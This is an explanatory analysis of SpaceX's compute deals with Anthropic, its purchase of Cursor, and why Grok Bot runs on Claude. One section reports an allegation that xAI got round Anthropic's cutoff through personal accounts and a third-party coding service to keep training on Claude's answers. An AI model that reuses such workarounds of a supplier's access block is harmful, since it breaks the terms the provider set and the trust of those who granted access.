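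SpaceX played down its dependence on Anthropic when the SEC asked about the contracts. It replied that if Anthropic left, other customers would easily take the capacity or SpaceX could use it for its own models. This was plausible during a shortage, but a customer paying $3.1 billion a month is harder to find than one paying $1.25 billion.

Anthropic relies on SpaceX too, though it plans to rely less on such deals. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. Anthropic did not name the short-term suppliers, but the $5 billion matches Customer B's payments, so about half of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending may have gone to SpaceX.

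Anthropic intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because its contracts with SpaceX are expensive and easy to end. But many of the replacements depend on other companies raising money to build data centres. Musk wrote on 25 October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that have little income outside AI data centres. Musk competes with those companies, so he has an interest in that claim. If he is right, Anthropic may need SpaceX for longer than it would like.

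### What SpaceX bought with Cursor

In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power in a deal that gave SpaceX the option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. Backing out would have cost SpaceX $10 billion in fees. In June, WPLG's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) described the decision to buy Cursor as an attempt to gain an edge over Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete.

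The purchase gave SpaceX a business that already sold access to Claude. Without the purchase, SpaceX would have had to set up its own accounts, billing and servers for Grok Bot and persuade Anthropic to supply a direct competitor.

In January 2026, engineers at xAI found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to "all its major competitors". By October, Grok Bot, a product from the same business, was running on Claude.

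Cursor also gave SpaceX a way to reach the programmers and employers who already paid for it. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that Cursor could distribute SpaceX's AI more widely and that records of how programmers work would help train Grok. Cursor expected SpaceX's GPUs to help it build stronger and cheaper models. It presented Grok 4.6, released two days before the announcement, as an early result of their joint work.

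*OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was withdrawing as a supplier because of Cursor's new owner. But within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI.

### Musk's talk to Cursor's staff

Musk first spoke to all of Cursor's staff in mid-August, around the day the purchase closed. The Information reconstructed the meeting from the accounts of five anonymous insiders, and Pearl (2026) summarised its report for Gizmodo in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*.

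According to this account, Musk told the staff that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets but that xAI had "fallen behind". He said Grok needed to catch up and that he wasn't used to losing. He praised Anthropic. He also said that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did.

The account is second-hand but consistent with Musk's public statements. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Pearl also cites an April Bloomberg report that xAI's staff often used Claude for coding.

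### Why SpaceX let Claude run Grok Bot

Reporters and analysts have suggested several motives for the October change. Musk's stated reason was that users should get the best outcome, but a company that has spent billions of dollars on its own models needs another reason to send work to a competitor.

Dellinger suggests that SpaceX may be moving away from trying to build the best model and towards supplying data centres to companies that still are. SpaceX's income supports this. Besides Anthropic and Google, it has a contract with Reflection AI, which makes open models and pays it $150 million a month, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). Musk has confirmed that Reflection trained its Beam model on Colossus. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which *AI* (Parekh, 2026) attributes to its AI business. That business had lost $2.5 billion in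 the first quarter, before the Anthropic deal.

SpaceX's spending is consistent with this reading. The company invested $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.7 billion in AI. But much of the AI spending pays for data centres that can be used to train Grok or serve tenants, so the total does not show which purpose SpaceX values more.

The Cursor purchase is harder to explain this way. A company that only wanted to rent out GPUs would have little reason to spend $60 billion in shares on a maker of coding tools. SpaceX also told investors that the market for AI infrastructure was worth $2.4 trillion and the market for business applications $22.7 trillion. Companies make such estimates to attract investors, but these suggest that SpaceX hoped to earn more from products like Grok Bot than from rent.

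Renting GPUs to Anthropic does not require SpaceX to use Claude. Dellinger argues that letting Anthropic do the computing would almost certainly be cheaper than running everything on Grok. That is doubtful at list prices, since Claude usually costs more per job. The argument is stronger if SpaceX can rent out the GPUs Grok would have used. At the June price, 100,000 GPUs would bring in about $385 million a month.

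Musk was evidently weighing this trade-off in November. Udinmwen reports that he warned engineers that wasting GPUs could cost them their jobs, and that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI. The article's headline quotes him warning against having to "sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX had also sidelined some internal projects, including Grok Imagine. This is the best evidence for the infrastructure reading, but Musk described selling compute as a danger, which suggests that he did not want SpaceX to become only a supplier of computing power.

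**One reading is that SpaceX is admitting Grok is weaker.** Musk's reported talk in August supports this, as do most published tests of Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. It also explains why Grok Bot switched to Opus 5.5 about two weeks after both models came out. If SpaceX had thought Grok 4.7 did the job as well as Opus 5.5, it would have had little reason to pay Anthropic.

By using Claude Opus 5.5, SpaceX admits that Grok 4.7 falls short, but not that future versions of Grok will. A few weeks before the announcement, Musk predicted that Grok would overtake every competitor by version 5. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and in early December the strongest public models still came from other companies. But SpaceX was training Grok 5 on some of its most valuable hardware, which would be a large expense for a model it expected to abandon.

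**Using Claude helps SpaceX keep its users while it improves Grok.** Customers who leave because of a Bot's mistakes may not return when Grok gets better. With Claude in the meantime, SpaceX keeps their subscriptions, saved routines and account connections, and it could later move the Bots back to its own model. IDC argued in September that OpenAI's withdrawal had given SpaceX a stronger incentive to improve Grok, since a better Grok would give the company more control over cost and supply.

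One problem with this reading is that Claude's work may be of little use for improving Grok. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs. If customers' privacy settings allow it, SpaceX could still learn what users ask for and where Bots fail, but it could not lawfully copy how Claude solves problems. Musk also presented the change as a lasting policy. He promised the best model for any task "going forward" and did not suggest that outside models were a stopgap.

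The second and third readings are compatible, and together they best explain the change to Grok Bot. The infrastructure reading explains where SpaceX's money comes from better than it explains why its Bots use Claude. The release of a competitive Grok 5 would be a good test. If SpaceX quickly moves most Bots to it, Claude was probably a temporary measure. If the Bots stay on Claude, SpaceX either meant its promise about the best model or has found a more profitable use for its GPUs.

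### What Anthropic's terms forbid

The ban on training matters because SpaceX makes Grok and also stores the work that Claude does for Grok Bot. If Claude finds an unpaid invoice in seven steps, for example, SpaceX can give the user the result as part of the ordinary service, but adding those steps to Grok's training data would break the rule.

WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes an allegation that xAI may have used personal accounts and the coding service Blackbox AI to keep training on Claude's answers after Anthropic cut it off in January. Anthropic expanded its business with SpaceX after the report appeared in June.

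A rule against training on outputs does not by itself forbid a competing product, such as Grok Bot, from using Claude. Anthropic has publicly supported Claude's presence in Cursor since SpaceX bought the company, but Brown's statement was about Cursor and came more than five weeks before Musk's announcement. Anthropic has not published an agreement that covers Grok Bot.

### Could Anthropic raise prices or withdraw Claude?

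Anthropic could do either unless a private contract prevents it. Grok Bot's subscribers pay a fixed price, so if Anthropic raised its prices, SpaceX would have to absorb the increase, reduce users' allowances or send less work to Claude. The last option limits how much Anthropic could charge, because Cursor can move jobs to Grok without asking its users.

Anthropic has withdrawn Claude from competitors before, as The State of AI recounts:

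- In June 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was trying to buy, with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.
- That summer it ended OpenAI's own access in a dispute over benchmarking.
- In January 2026 it cut off xAI's engineers.

By that standard, Cursor was an obvious candidate to lose access to Claude once SpaceX owned it. IDC suggests that Anthropic may have kept supplying Cursor because of the value of SpaceX's computing power. The dates support this, since Anthropic cut off xAI four months before the Colossus agreement and chose to keep supplying Cursor three months after it. OpenAI's departure also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to stay, since it left Claude with less competition inside a popular coding tool.

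The Colossus contracts give SpaceX only limited means to retaliate. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude in December 2026, SpaceX could not have ended either agreement before April 2027, and ending both would have cost it $3.1 billion a month until it found new tenants. Anthropic would also have had to consider that it might later want to extend the agreements or rent more capacity.

### How quickly Grok Bot could switch

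Cursor could probably move Bots to another model within hours, but the replacement might not work as well, and daily routines that have worked for months could start to fail. Cursor would need to adjust its instructions and test the new model on long jobs and against prompt injection.

Cursor also has fewer suppliers to choose from than it did in the summer. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, its main options would be Grok, Google's models and open models it can run itself. Grok 4.7 is the most practical replacement, because SpaceX trained it for Grok Bot and controls its supply. Users would probably notice a drop in quality on difficult jobs, but the service would keep running.

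OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, long enough to compare replacements and warn business customers. With the five days that Windsurf got, Cursor would have to switch first and fix problems afterwards.

### What Anthropic gains and risks

Anthropic earns money from Grok Bot and reaches people who might never subscribe to Claude. Refusing to supply Claude would not necessarily have won Anthropic those customers, since SpaceX could have used Grok or a Google model instead. Supplying it also helps Anthropic stay on good terms with the company that may provide half of its computing power.

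The main risk to Anthropic is that it helps a competitor build a customer base and then loses those customers. Grok Bot's users deal with SpaceX and may not know that the product uses Claude. If SpaceX replaces Claude with Grok 5, Anthropic loses the revenue and has no direct way to win those users back.

As a customer, SpaceX can also see which jobs Claude does well, and as a supplier it can see how much computing power Anthropic needs. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might use what they learn to compete with Anthropic, or put their own needs first when capacity is short. The same reasoning applies to SpaceX, which told its own investors that it could take back Anthropic's capacity for internal projects.

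For now, the contracts limit that danger. *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (钛媒体, 2026) reported on 10 November that Anthropic had repeated the October terms in a filing and still expected the last of the capacity in December. Neither company can give notice until January 2027, just after Anthropic's payments are due to reach their full rate.
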